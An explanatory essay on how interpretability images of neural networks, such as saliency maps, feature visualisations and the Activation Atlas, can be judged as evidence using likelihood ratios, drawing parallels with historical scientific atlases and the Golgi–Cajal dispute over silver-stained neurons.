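# When Interpretability Images Count as Evidence Rather Than Persuasion

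## What interpretability images are, and what makes an image evidence

Interpretability is the effort to find out what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Researchers often present their results as pictures, such as heatmaps, synthetic images, panels of examples, or diagrams of boxes and arrows. An interpretability image is any picture offered as a view of what happens inside a trained model. Some of these images bear on practical decisions, as when a heatmap accompanies a computer's reading of a medical scan. Whether an image is evidence for a claim about the model depends on how it was made and on whether it would have looked much the same if the claim were false.

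### Networks, activations, units and features

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier takes the colour values of pixels and returns a score for each kind of object on its list. A language model takes text, cut into words and fragments of words, and returns a probability for each possible next fragment. Layers of small computing elements connect the input to the output. Each element multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs improve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The finished weights have no labels to explain what they do.

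An activation is the number that a part of the network produces for a given input. A unit is a single neuron or, in networks that process images, a channel, which is one detector repeated at every position in the picture. In the simplest case, a unit would track one recognisable thing. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a neuron's activation is large wherever the word "blue" appears in a text and close to zero elsewhere, and turning the neuron up or down shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing and are usually called polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on synthetic images of what units respond to, shows one that reacts to cats, foxes and cars.

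For this reason, researchers often look at directions across many units. If a layer's activations form a list *h*, a direction is a second list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives one number, the strength of that direction for a given input. A feature is a unit or direction that researchers say stands for something recognisable. One tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. In 2024, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and reported features for famous people, countries and cities.

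Authors disagree about how much the word "feature" implies. Barez and colleagues reserve it for something that both predicts a concept and affects the model's behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use it for any subspace of the activations and require further evidence to establish what that subspace means. If a picture is based on the second definition but a reader assumes the first, the reader will wrongly believe that someone tested whether the feature predicts a concept and affects behaviour.

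Four kinds of interpretability image are common:

- A saliency map is a heatmap over an input, usually a photograph, that marks the parts on which the model's output is said to depend. In the basic version, a pixel is bright if a tiny change to it would change the output a lot.
- A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that a program computes to make a chosen unit respond strongly. The program typically starts from random noise and alters the pixels step by step in whatever direction raises the unit's activation.
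- An example panel displays the inputs from some collection that activate a feature most. A person or another model reads the panel and gives the feature a label.
- An attribution graph is a diagram of features and the estimated influences between them for one prompt, the text given to a language model. Its nodes stand for features, and its arrows run from the words of the prompt towards the word that the model produces next.

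### One image from model to page

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes how a saliency map is made, including steps that most papers cover in only a line in the appendix. One of its images shows which pixels of a photograph matter for a classifier's "gazelle" score.

The researchers first chose a model, Inception v3, which had learned to sort photographs from a large labelled collection, and then a photograph. Inception v3 normally takes square inputs of a fixed size, so somebody has to crop or squash the photograph first, and anything outside the crop can never be highlighted. They then chose which number inside the network to explain. They used the class score for gazelle, *S*, but could have used the score for another animal or the activation of any unit earlier in the network. Makers of feature visualisations also have to choose a target. *Feature Visualization*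 lists a neuron at one position, a whole channel, a whole layer and a class score as separate targets, which produce different images.

The basic saliency map is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, ∂*S*/∂*x*. For the gazelle it gave a scatter of bright dots that matched the animal only roughly. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the dots appear because the derivative fluctuates sharply with changes to the photograph that are too small to matter, though the dots might instead accurately reflect how the network works. To support their conjecture, they plotted the derivative for one pixel along a path between two photographs that look identical to a human. To reduce the fluctuations, they added random noise to the photograph, computed the map, repeated this with fresh noise and averaged the results.

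That remedy has two settings, the amount of noise and the number of repeats. The researchers settled on noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and found little visible change beyond 50 repeats. They had no known right answer to check against, so they judged the settings by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object. This is a reasonable way to get a legible picture, but it means the finished map matches the gazelle's outline partly because of the tuning, and a reader cannot count all of that match as a discovery about the network.

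At this point the computer holds a grid of positive and negative numbers, and the maker still has to decide how to display it. The maker can show the sign in two colours or discard it; *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a test of such methods, uses both displays. A few pixels usually have far higher values than the rest, which can make a map come out almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues capped the scale at the 99th percentile. Some makers multiply the map by the photograph. The result looks sharper, but the added detail may come from the photograph, and if black has the value zero, a black ball on a white background will never show up, however much the network depends on it. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) compares three other ways to show the same numbers: a cut-out mask, contour lines and a continuous heatmap. A very common choice is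 a transparent overlay running from red through green to blue. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), a study of how people understand a classifier's decisions, notes that these colours can interfere with those of the picture underneath.

Last, researchers choose which results to print. Smilkov and colleagues looked at a random sample of 200 photographs, printed three on which their method made a large difference beside three on which it made little difference, and put more than 200 on a website. Other papers print only the best cases. *Feature Visualization* discloses in a caption that the directions it displays were "hand-picked for interpretability".

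These choices are all legitimate and unavoidable. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how far they can change the conclusion for one kind of result, the circuit. A circuit is a subset of a network's internal connections that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour, and papers usually draw it as a diagram. The model was GPT-2 small, an early language model, and the behaviour was completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of search settings, with every option taken from a published implementation, and 7,561 of them yielded a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a plain statement, and the statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, at 41.1%, placed the behaviour in the early layers of the network, and the next most common, at 28.5%, placed it in the late ones. Among circuits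 of equal size, the statements differed in about 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for connections drawn at random, so the circuits were not noise. The study covers only one small model and one task, but a reader shown just one of these circuit diagrams could not have known that an equally competent analyst could have printed a contradictory one.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that measurement choices are part of the evidence. Weighing those choices requires a definition of evidence that allows for them.

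### Evidence as a ratio of two probabilities

An image supports a claim to the extent that the image is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(image, if the claim is true) ÷ P(image, if the claim is false)

By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the image equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio. A belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1.

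Suppose a reader starts at even odds on the claim that a certain unit detects dogs, then sees a picture full of dog-like shapes that would appear 90% of the time if the claim were true. If such a picture would also appear 80% of the time when the claim is false, perhaps because the method tends to produce eyes and fur whatever the unit does, the odds are multiplied by 0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.125, and belief rises from 50% to about 53%. If it would appear only 5% of the time when the claim is false, the odds are multiplied by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, and belief rises to 18/19, or about 95%. The picture is the same in both cases, so the reader can't tell from the picture alone how strongly it supports the claim. The reader also needs to know how often the method would produce such a picture if the unit were doing something else.

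Where a reader should end up also depends on where they started. A reader who gave the claim only a 10% chance should end at about 67% after seeing the stronger picture. Ten independent pictures with a ratio of 1.125 each would have a combined ratio of about 3.2, enough to raise belief from 50% to 76%. Ten pictures made by one method with the same settings are not independent, so they should raise it less. If the method puts eyes and fur into everything, the tenth picture adds almost nothing to the first.

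The likelihood ratio compares how probable it is, under each hypothesis, that a picture like this one would be published, so it depends on every choice that led to publication. If a researcher tries many units or settings and publishes the most striking result, a striking picture is likely under either hypothesis. This selection effect can be large even when each picture is accurate.

Hardly anyone can put exact figures on these probabilities, but researchers can often test the lower one by running the same method on a case where the claim is known to be false. They usually use a randomised baseline, a network of the same design with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) did this with BERT, a language model, giving a randomly weighted copy 300 sentences from film reviews. A chart of the copy's activations showed scattered correlations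 with whether a review was favourable, and a simple classifier trained on those activations predicted this better than chance. A standard statistical correction should remove the scattered correlations, but the classifier's success is harder to dismiss because even random weights pass on some information about the input words.

A randomised baseline tests only one way a claim could be false. A trained network may have learned a great deal but not what the caption names, and estimating how likely the picture would be in that case requires a different comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes a range of baselines, including networks with only some blocks randomised and networks stopped partway through training.

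Persuasion is a change in belief that does not track the likelihood ratio. A reader who goes from 50% to 95% on seeing the dog picture has responded correctly if the ratio is 18. If the ratio is 1.125, the reader should have gone only to about 53%, and the other 42 points are persuasion. This can happen without anyone intending to mislead, and the maker of the image may be the first person it persuades. Readers can also make the opposite error and leave their beliefs unchanged after seeing a dull table with a high ratio. Psychologists have run experiments with images of brain scans to test whether pictures push belief further than they should.

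### Three claims that one image may carry

An interpretability image usually comes with more than one claim. A caption such as "this unit detects dogs" can mean that a pattern exists, that it is typical, or that the model uses it. The same image can be strong evidence for one of these claims and almost no evidence for another, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The most modest reading of an image is that a pattern exists, meaning that some inputs or some synthetic image produce a particular response in a particular unit. One well-made picture can establish this, provided the pattern is not an artefact of the method.

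Calling the pattern typical means that it describes the unit's behaviour in general. A pattern can activate a unit without being typical in this sense, as an example in *Feature Visualization* shows. The first synthetic image for one unit resembles the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the program had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the photographs that activated the unit included a spoon of roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. The article concludes that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the same problem with a feature labelled "code error". The feature also fires on much that is not a code error, so a monitor that shut the system down whenever it fired would give too many false alarms. A finding about one network may also not be typical of other networks. Biderman, Khan and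 colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training.

The claim that the model uses the pattern is a claim about cause and effect. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, when a language model declines to answer a harmful request. If certain activations predict refusals, then information about refusal is present at that point in the network. But the model may not rely on those activations, because something earlier in the network could drive both them and the refusal. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the rate of refusal changes. If it does, the researcher has shown that this change has this effect under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the only mechanism of refusal or that the effect will persist on new kinds of request.

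Interventions can also understate a component's importance. Hu and colleagues cite work in which researchers switched off parts of a language model and later parts partly made up for the loss, so a small effect did not prove that the switched-off parts were unimportant. They therefore distinguish causal relevance, which means that changing a component changes behaviour, from causal role, which is the operation the component performs. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) objects to the common shortcut of reporting a good validation score instead of the assumptions that would justify a causal reading.

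### Leavitt and Morcos on falsifiable interpretability

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) gave an early, general statement of the problem in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and that this had already produced illusory progress. The workshop version opens with Karl Popper's warning that "if we are uncritical we shall always find what we want". They named several obstacles: vague hypotheses, unverified methods, too little measurement, too few experiments with human users, and the "seductive allure" of visualisation. A vivid graphic, they wrote, can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful to its subject.

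Leavitt and Morcos took saliency maps as their first case. Several methods gave nearly the same map after researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones. These maps emphasise edges, which also catch the human eye, so they looked sensible even when the weights were random. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that the methods gave the desired answer "regardless of whether or not it was true", which means the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

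Leavitt and Morcos's other case was the study of single units. They argued that a picture of what excites a neuron encourages three assumptions: that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a distinct part of the task, and that the neuron is representative of the network. The first can fail badly. For a neuron that responds to random static, a program searching for the input that excites it most may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. They challenged the second by citing evidence that removing a neuron famous for tracking whether a product review was positive or negative barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. They had also trained networks under a penalty that discouraged units from specialising in particular classes of image, and these networks worked about as well as those trained without it, and sometimes better.

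The most useful part of the paper for a reader of images is a series of four hypotheses, each an improvement on the last. The first, that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, is too vague to be proven wrong. The second, that such neurons should exist if they matter, is testable, but they might well exist even if they did not matter. The third predicts that removing them will lower the network's accuracy. The fourth and strongest predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are, and contrasts this with a rival prediction about directions across many units. Each successive hypothesis predicts an outcome that would be less likely if the hypothesis were false, so a successful prediction has a higher likelihood ratio. Most interpretability images, taken alone, support only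 the second hypothesis.

Leavitt and Morcos say that their strongest version separates what is necessary for performance from what is sufficient, yet it calls for removal experiments, and they explain earlier in the paper that removing single neurons from a trained network cannot show sufficiency. They still see a role for pictures. They consider intuition indispensable for forming hypotheses, but ask researchers to be sceptical of a result in proportion to how intuitive it feels.

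## Scientific atlases and the choice of a typical specimen

Anyone who presents a picture as typical has to choose an exemplar, the specimen or example that stands for its kind. Makers of scientific atlases have faced this choice since the sixteenth century. These atlases are volumes of carefully chosen pictures, of organs, plants, constellations or instrument readings, that members of a field use to learn what to look for. No two livers are alike, so the maker of an anatomical atlas has to print one particular liver, a composite of several, or an improved one.

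In *The Image of Objectivity* (1992), the historians of science Daston and Galison used atlases to trace how scientists' idea of a good picture changed. Their later book, *Objectivity* (2007), distinguishes three ideals. Under truth-to-nature, dominant in the eighteenth century, the maker draws a perfected type and leaves out the peculiarities of individual specimens. Under mechanical objectivity, which emerged in the mid-nineteenth century, the maker lets a procedure or instrument produce the image and refrains from improving it. Under trained judgement, a twentieth-century ideal, experts select and interpret the images, and readers learn to do the same.

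### Albinus's perfected skeleton

Bernhard Siegfried Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, published an atlas of the human skeleton and muscles in 1747. He chose the skeleton himself and explained in the preface that it had to be male, of middle height, well proportioned and without deformity, with all its parts "beautiful and pleasing to the eye". He corrected its remaining imperfections in the drawing, as a portrait painter removes a blemish from a handsome face.

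He was still very strict about measurement. He cleaned and reassembled the skeleton, propped it up, and checked the position of the hips, chest and collarbones against a very thin man who stood naked beside it. His artist, Jan Wandelaar, then drew it through grids. Ambrosio (2015), in *Objectivity and Representative Practices across Artistic and Scientific Visualisation*, explains that an artist who stands close to a skeleton sees its middle straight on but its head and feet at an angle, which distorts the proportions. Wandelaar therefore drew the outline from 40 Rhenish feet away, about 12.5 metres, through a grid of 7.3-centimetre squares, and copied it square by square onto paper ruled in the same way. At that distance, an artist level with the middle of a skeleton 1.7 metres tall sees the head and feet only about 4 degrees off centre, compared with about 34 degrees from 4 feet away. A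 second grid, with squares a tenth of the size, helped Wandelaar add the details, although historians disagree about how it worked.

The grids helped Albinus avoid errors of proportion, and his rule for choosing and correcting the skeleton helped him avoid mistaking one person's peculiarities for human anatomy. If the atlas had shown a crooked rib, students who had never seen another skeleton would have learned that ribs are crooked. But the rule also allowed his opinions about perfection to influence the plates. Daston and Galison note that he assumed a perfect skeleton was male. A reader also can't tell from a finished plate which parts he corrected, or how far ordinary skeletons depart from it. The plates are therefore good evidence of which bones people have and how they fit together, but poor evidence of how much skeletons vary.

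### Worthington's splashes

In *The Splash of a Drop* (1895), the English physicist Arthur Worthington describes a case in which photographs replaced an ideal type. He had begun studying splashes about eighteen years earlier. A splash changes too fast for the eye to separate its stages, so he arranged to see one stage at a time. In near darkness, his apparatus released a drop and an ivory ball at the same moment. The ball hit a plate and triggered a spark that lit the splash for an instant. To see a later stage, he lowered the plate. If the ball fell one foot, lowering the plate by a quarter of an inch delayed the spark by about 0.0026 seconds.

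Worthington drew what he saw, repeated each stage with fresh drops, and moved on to the next. One series of 30 drawings shows a drop of mercury hitting glass after a three-inch fall. The 30 stages, from impact to rebound, take about a twentieth of a second. The drop spreads into a disc with about 24 rays, which join in pairs to form a rim with 12 even lobes.

No two splashes were the same, partly because each drop clung slightly to the glass that held it and wobbled as it fell. Worthington made many drawings of each stage and picked a set that formed a continuous sequence. He acknowledged that the selection required judgement and depended on a theory of how the liquid moved, and warned his audience that the result was "not a mechanical record".

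In 1894, more sensitive photographic plates allowed Worthington and a colleague, R. S. Cole, to photograph splashes using a spark that probably lasted less than ten millionths of a second. The photographs agreed with Worthington's drawings in many details, but the rays and arms were much less regular. He then looked through his original drawings and found that many of them showed irregular splashes too. He had left these out of his published work for years because the same irregularity never occurred twice, and he had come to think in terms of an "Auto-Splash", an ideal splash that might never happen.

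Worthington's eyes had also misled him. When he briefly projected a photograph of an irregular splash, most viewers called it a regular star and were surprised when they examined it in steady light. Several times he watched a splash while the camera recorded it and noted "quite regular", but the photograph showed an irregular one. He suspected that observers attend to a part of the rim where the rays are evenly spaced and imagine the rest. These were informal demonstrations, and he conceded that the darkness needed for photography made the splash harder to see. Still, they show that an honest observer could draw a regular splash after seeing an irregular one. A symmetrical drawing was likely whether or not the splash was symmetrical, so its likelihood ratio for the claim of symmetry was close to 1.

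Worthington's ideal splash had some physical basis. Surface tension makes a ring of liquid break up into evenly spaced drops, which he demonstrated with a ring of mercury and used to explain the splash's rays. His symmetrical drawings illustrated this mechanism well but misrepresented individual splashes.

Photographs guarded against the influence of the observer's theory but introduced errors of their own. Black streaks in some of Worthington's pictures came from soot that the drop had picked up from the smoked glass it had rested on. Some of his early photographs recorded only the outline of the drop where it touched the plate. Some later atlas makers came to treat visible flaws as a mark of honesty. Daston and Galison describe how Erwin Christeller deliberately left ragged edges of tissue in the photographs in his 1927 atlas of diseased organs. Worthington also changed his practice, and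 *A Study of Splashes* (1908) has 197 illustrations from instantaneous photographs.

A reader cannot tell from a photograph of one splash whether that splash was typical, and the problem is more serious in medicine, where a doctor has to distinguish a harmless variation from a disease. Rudolf Grashey's X-ray atlases, first published in the early twentieth century, included striking but harmless deviations so that doctors would recognise the limits of the normal. According to Daston and Galison, atlas makers had come to distrust their own judgement about what was typical and left that judgement to the reader.

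### The Gibbs atlas and the trained eye

Readers who have to judge for themselves need training, and F. A. and E. L. Gibbs published their *Atlas of Electroencephalography* in 1941 to provide it. Electroencephalography, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity as wavy lines. Borck's *Brainwaves* traces the many contradictory ways researchers read these lines between 1929, when Hans Berger published the first human recording, and mid-century, when EEG became an established method of diagnosis.

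In their preface, the Gibbses hoped that readers would learn to see "at a glance" what had taken others many hours to find. They recommended measurements wherever possible, but thought the most valuable instrument was a "seeing eye", which came only from complete familiarity with such recordings. They were content to call its criteria subjective. They compared this skill to telling members of two peoples apart, which they suggested a practised eye can often do better than any set of body measurements.

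The Gibbses chose the exemplars for their atlas by relying on an expert's recognition of a pattern. This guarded against relying on a single measurement that misses a complex pattern. It also kept any mistake the experts shared, because a confident reading feels the same whether or not the pattern indicates a disease. Doctors could find such mistakes only by comparing the readings with other evidence about the patient. *Electroencephalography*, a clinical article that cites the Gibbs atlas, recommends EEG as a supplement to the patient's history, a neurological examination, X-rays and tests of blood and spinal fluid.

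### Why agreement is not accuracy

Daston and Galison argue that every science needs "working objects", manageable specimens or images that a community uses in place of nature's variety. An atlas supplies these and teaches students which objects are exemplary, which details to ignore and what angle to look from. Two doctors in different cities who have learned from the same atlas can then use the same word for the same pattern and check each other's work. Without a shared atlas, they might disagree only because they had sorted their cases differently.

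Readers trained on the same atlas agree partly because they had the same training. Suppose they learn a rule from the atlas for sorting recordings into healthy and diseased, and the rule is right for 70 recordings in every 100. Readers who apply it perfectly will agree about all 100 and be right about 70. Now suppose two readers with different training are also each right 70% of the time, but make their mistakes independently. Both are right about 49 recordings in 100 (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong about 9 (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree on only 58. When they agree, they are right 49 times out of 58, or about 84% of the time. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than agreement between readers who learned the same rule. To find out how accurate the atlas is, somebody has to compare readings based on it with something that does not depend on it, such as an operation, a post-mortem or the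 later course of an illness.

### Objections to the three-stage history

Several atlases, including some that Daston and Galison discuss, fit badly into a history of three successive stages. William Cheselden's artists drew bones with a camera obscura, a device that projects an image onto a surface, for an atlas published in 1733. William Hunter's 1774 atlas of the pregnant womb showed individual bodies exactly as seen, long before mechanical objectivity. In 1902, when photography was well established, the anatomist Johannes Sobotta combined two or three specimens in some of his figures and assembled mosaics of photographs to constrain the artist's drawing.

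Daston and Galison reply that their chronology describes a tendency and that several approaches existed side by side. They also distinguish the practice from the motive. Hunter preferred individual bodies for their elegance and did not distrust his own judgement, whereas atlas makers a century later saw theirs as a danger. Galison made the case again in a chapter of *Objectivity in Science* (2015), writing that mechanical objectivity "supplemented but did not eliminate" truth-to-nature, which in some ways continues today. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the account as a history of stages. If all three ideals can be present at any date after 1900, we can infer little from an atlas's date about how its maker chose the pictures. The claim that scientists before the nineteenth century seldom worried about their own influence on an image can still be tested.

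Ambrosio makes a different criticism, that Daston and Galison say little about the part artists played. Wandelaar both drew and engraved Albinus's plates, which avoided the mistakes that often arose when a drawing passed to a separate engraver. He also persuaded Albinus to let him fill the backgrounds, in which he included a rhinoceros. Twenty years earlier, a publisher had commissioned Wandelaar to copy an old-fashioned picture of an armoured rhinoceros for a travel book. He copied it, but added a second picture that followed the book's written description and gave the animal smooth skin and two horns. The example shows that artists made their own decisions about what was true to nature and so helped choose what appeared in an atlas, though it leaves the three ideals intact.

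### The Activation Atlas

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues borrowed the name "atlas" for a new kind of interpretability image. They wanted an overview of what a whole layer of a network responds to, because pictures of single units or single photographs give only a narrow view. They built their atlas from InceptionV1, an image classifier, in four steps that do not all follow the same ideal.

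The researchers began by running a million photographs through the network, chosen at random from its training collection. From each photograph they recorded one layer's activations at one random position away from the edges. This gave a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers each. Random selection is a form of mechanical objectivity, since nobody could favour photographs that produced attractive results. The researchers still had to choose the collection and the layer.

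Next, a program called UMAP arranged the million lists as points on a plane, with similar lists close together. No plane can preserve all the relationships among lists of 512 numbers, so the program keeps only some of the local ones. The procedure is again mechanical, but experts used trained judgement to choose it and its settings. Carter and colleagues say the result can be very sensitive to those settings, and that another common program, t-SNE, could produce a different layout. For atlases of a single class, they switched to t-SNE because it generally gave better results.

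They then drew a grid over the plane and averaged the activations within each cell. Much like Albinus, they aimed to replace many varied individuals with a type, and the average may not match any activation the network has produced. Their method is closer to that of Francis Galton, who in 1878 exposed one photographic plate to the portraits of several criminals, hoping to obtain a typical face without relying on an artist. A mechanical average guards against an illustrator's personal preferences, but it can also blend unlike things. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen cell size can hide important features.

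Finally, for each cell, a program searched for a synthetic image that would produce something like the cell's average activation. The researchers adjusted the search to get better pictures, and they say they do not fully understand why one of the adjustments helps. Such images can be unreliable even when the averages behind them are sound. Each cell is also labeled with the class that its average activation most supports, according to an approximate calculation. In the earlier layers these labels can be "somewhat chaotic".

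Carter and colleagues' choice of a grid over clustering resembles Albinus's decision more than their other choices do. Clustering programs look for groups among the activations themselves, and the centre of such a group is close to activations that the network really produces. A grid on a flattened map does not guarantee this. The researchers tried clustering but preferred the grid, partly because it lets a reader zoom in and out, and partly because the images from clustering were "subjectively worse and less interpretable". However, an image can be hard to interpret because the method is poor or because the network's categories do not match human ones. If researchers choose a method for its legible pictures, a reader should not take that legibility as evidence that the network's categories match human ones.

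The finished atlas looks like a map. In a middle layer, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, then to bare ground, beaches and open water. Carter and colleagues guide the reader through these regions much as an expert would, and say that they "cherry-picked" some close-ups for brevity. They also published interactive versions that readers can explore, so the final judgement rests with the reader, as it did with the Gibbs atlas. They caution that smooth paths across the map, such as one from a single person to a crowd, may not be smooth among the original activations. The article does not include an atlas of an untrained network, so a reader cannot tell how much of the layout depends on what the network learned, since even random weights might place photographs of water near each other.

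### The baseball and the shark

The article's most persuasive evidence comes from an experiment that the atlas suggested. Carter and colleagues compared the activations that favour "grey whale" with those that favour "great white shark". One synthetic image on the shark side looked partly like teeth in a pink mouth and partly like the red stitching on a baseball, and its label suggested baseballs. They inferred that the network used one detector for both. If so, adding a baseball to an image of a whale should make the network more likely to classify it as a shark.

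They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top classification changed to great white shark. When they enlarged the baseball, the classification changed to baseball. By similar reasoning, they changed the classification of a snorkeller to scuba diver by adding a patch that resembled part of a steam locomotive, apparently because the network used the same detector for locomotives and air tanks. Adding noodles to a frying pan, to change the classification to wok, had a weaker effect.

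The researchers then tested ten patches on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended one in about 40% of the photographs. That rose to about 50% with whichever corner and size worked best, though picking the best of several attempts will raise any success rate. The researchers also pasted on patches of random noise, to check whether the baseball worked merely by covering part of the whale.

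Few people would have guessed that adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale could make the network label it a shark, so the successful prediction is much stronger evidence than the map's appearance. It helps show whether the model uses the pattern, which no picture of activations can establish alone. But the researchers changed only the photograph and did not intervene inside the network, so the result does not prove that a single shared detector was responsible. A stricter test would use other everyday objects as patches, to see whether the atlas predicts which ones work better than chance would. The researchers add that many comparisons between classes reveal no such patch, that some of the synthetic images lead to patches with no effect, and that they tested only one model. The experiment therefore supports a few specific readings of the atlas but does not test its overall layout.

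The Activation Atlas is also less useful for comparison than the older atlases were. Doctors could compare a new patient with the Gibbses' recordings, but Carter and colleagues say that it is hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks. Even within one network, similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers, so a researcher who has learned to read one atlas has to start again with the next.

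Every region of the map also depends on which photographs the researchers sampled. They used the training photographs to learn what the network had learned to recognise, and found that 100,000 activations were often enough. Sampling more of the same photographs can't make up for what the collection lacks. For example, the people in the atlas have a uniform skin colour, which the researchers suspect reflects the training data. If the network responds distinctively to something absent from the sample, no cell will contain that response, and the map won't indicate that it is missing.

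## Silver-stained neurons and the dispute between Golgi and Cajal

In 1873, the Italian physician Camillo Golgi published a stain that blackens only a few of the cells in a slice of brain, without anyone choosing which ones. It gave anatomists their first complete views of single nerve cells, but they disagreed for decades about what those views showed. Golgi believed that the fibres of nerve cells form one continuous network. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the same stain and concluded that nerve cells are separate and only touch. The two men shared a Nobel Prize in 1906 and contradicted each other in their lectures. They also disagreed about whether tiny projections on the cells were part of the cells or deposits of silver.

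### The black reaction

A nerve cell, or neuron, typically has a cell body, several branching dendrites and one long fibre called the axon. Before 1873, anatomists coloured brain tissue with dyes such as carmine and haematoxylin, which showed the cell bodies and the thick bases of their branches but not the finest branches. In 1872, the German anatomist Joseph von Gerlach proposed, based on such slides, that dendrites fuse into a network from which some axons arise. Historians call this the reticular theory.

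Golgi developed his stain in the kitchen of his apartment while he was chief physician of a hospital for the chronically ill. *The Original Histological Slides of Camillo Golgi and His Discoveries* (Bentivoglio, Cotrufo and colleagues, 2019) describes how he hardened blocks of brain in potassium dichromate for a day to seven weeks or more, then moved them to a weak solution of silver nitrate. In what Golgi called the black reaction, the two chemicals form silver chromate, a dark solid that fills some cells completely.

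According to Bock, in *Cajal, Golgi, Nansen, Schäfer and the Neuron Doctrine*, the silver stain turns only 1 to 5% of the cells in view black, and nobody knows why. The black cells stand out against a clear yellow background. Slices have to be thick, because a neuron's branches spread in all directions and a thin slice would cut them off. If every cell in a thick slice turned black, no single cell would be visible, which is why *Circuits and Synapses* (Thomson, 2021) calls the stain's unreliability fortunate.

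Sparse staining also makes it hard to see how cells connect. If each cell turns black independently of its neighbours, the chance that both cells at a point of contact are black is between 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01) and 1 in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). Nearly every black fibre therefore seems to end beside cells the observer can't see, and the observer can't be sure whether the fibre stops there or only the silver does. On the other hand, if silver fills one cell to its tips and leaves its neighbours clear, there is probably some boundary between them. The strength of that argument depends on why the silver stops where it does, which nobody could explain.

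### Two readings of one stain

Golgi's first results led him to reject Gerlach's network of dendrites. He followed dendrites to their ends and found that they did not fuse. He also discovered that axons have side branches. In some neurons the main axon remained distinct, but in others it divided again and again until he lost track of it. In the caption to one plate, he wrote that an axon had become too thin to follow and was "destined to get lost in the diffuse net". He concluded that axon branches from all parts of the grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the cell bodies, together form a "diffuse nerve network".

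Cajal first saw a slide stained by Golgi's method in 1887, at the Madrid house of the psychiatrist Luis Simarro. The next year he published a study of the bird cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, in a journal that he edited and paid for himself. He agreed with Golgi that dendrites end freely and added that axons do too. He had looked for anastomoses, places where two branches join, and found none.

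DeFelipe (2025) points out in *Cajal and the discovery of the Golgi method* that anatomists at the time had similar microscopes and prepared tissue in similar ways. DeFelipe attributes the disagreement mainly to Cajal's exceptional eye for detail, but differences in preparation probably mattered too. Cajal stained his tissue twice and preferred embryos and young animals, whose fibres have less myelin, a fatty covering that hinders the silver. His slices were about 100 micrometres thick, whereas two of Golgi's surviving slices measure between 150 and 200. In a thick slice, fibres at different depths appear to cross, and Bentivoglio and colleagues suggest that this made it hard for Golgi to follow individual axons.

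The two Nobel lectures disagree about the same fibres in the cerebellum. Small cells near its surface send axons down towards large neurons called Purkinje cells. Ramón y Cajal (1906), in *The structure and connexions of neurons*, described these axons as ending in a tight nest of branches around the body of each Purkinje cell. Golgi (1906), in *The neuron doctrine*, argued that they only pass close to the Purkinje cells and continue into the network below, and he showed a drawing of this. Anatomists now accept Cajal's version. Cajal and the anatomist Aleksander Dogiel both found the nests with a second stain, methylene blue, which supported his description.

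Dogiel was also wrong in 1893, when he drew two neurons from a human retina as joined by a thick shared dendrite. He had used a camera lucida, which lets an observer see the specimen and the drawing paper at once and trace one onto the other. The device suited the ideal of mechanical objectivity, but as DeFelipe notes, it did not prevent the mistake. It helps an observer get positions and proportions right, but where two dendrites touch or cross, the observer still has to decide whether to draw them as one.

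An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points closer than about 200 nanometres, and the gap between two neurons is far narrower, so two neurons that touched would look the same as two that had fused. A picture of one contact therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and could not settle the question. Useful evidence had to come from fibres that clearly ended, or from experiments that did not depend on how the contact looked.

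### Spines or silver deposits

In the same 1888 paper, Cajal reported that the dendrites of Purkinje cells are covered with short projections, which he named spines. At first he suspected that they were precipitated silver, but he changed his mind because they were always present, even on slides where the rest of the staining was delicate. *The dendritic spine story* (DeFelipe, 2015) recounts that Golgi and Albert von Kölliker, the leading German specialist in the microscopic structure of tissue, took the spines for needle-shaped crystals of silver chromate on the cell surface. Their early drawings show smooth dendrites.

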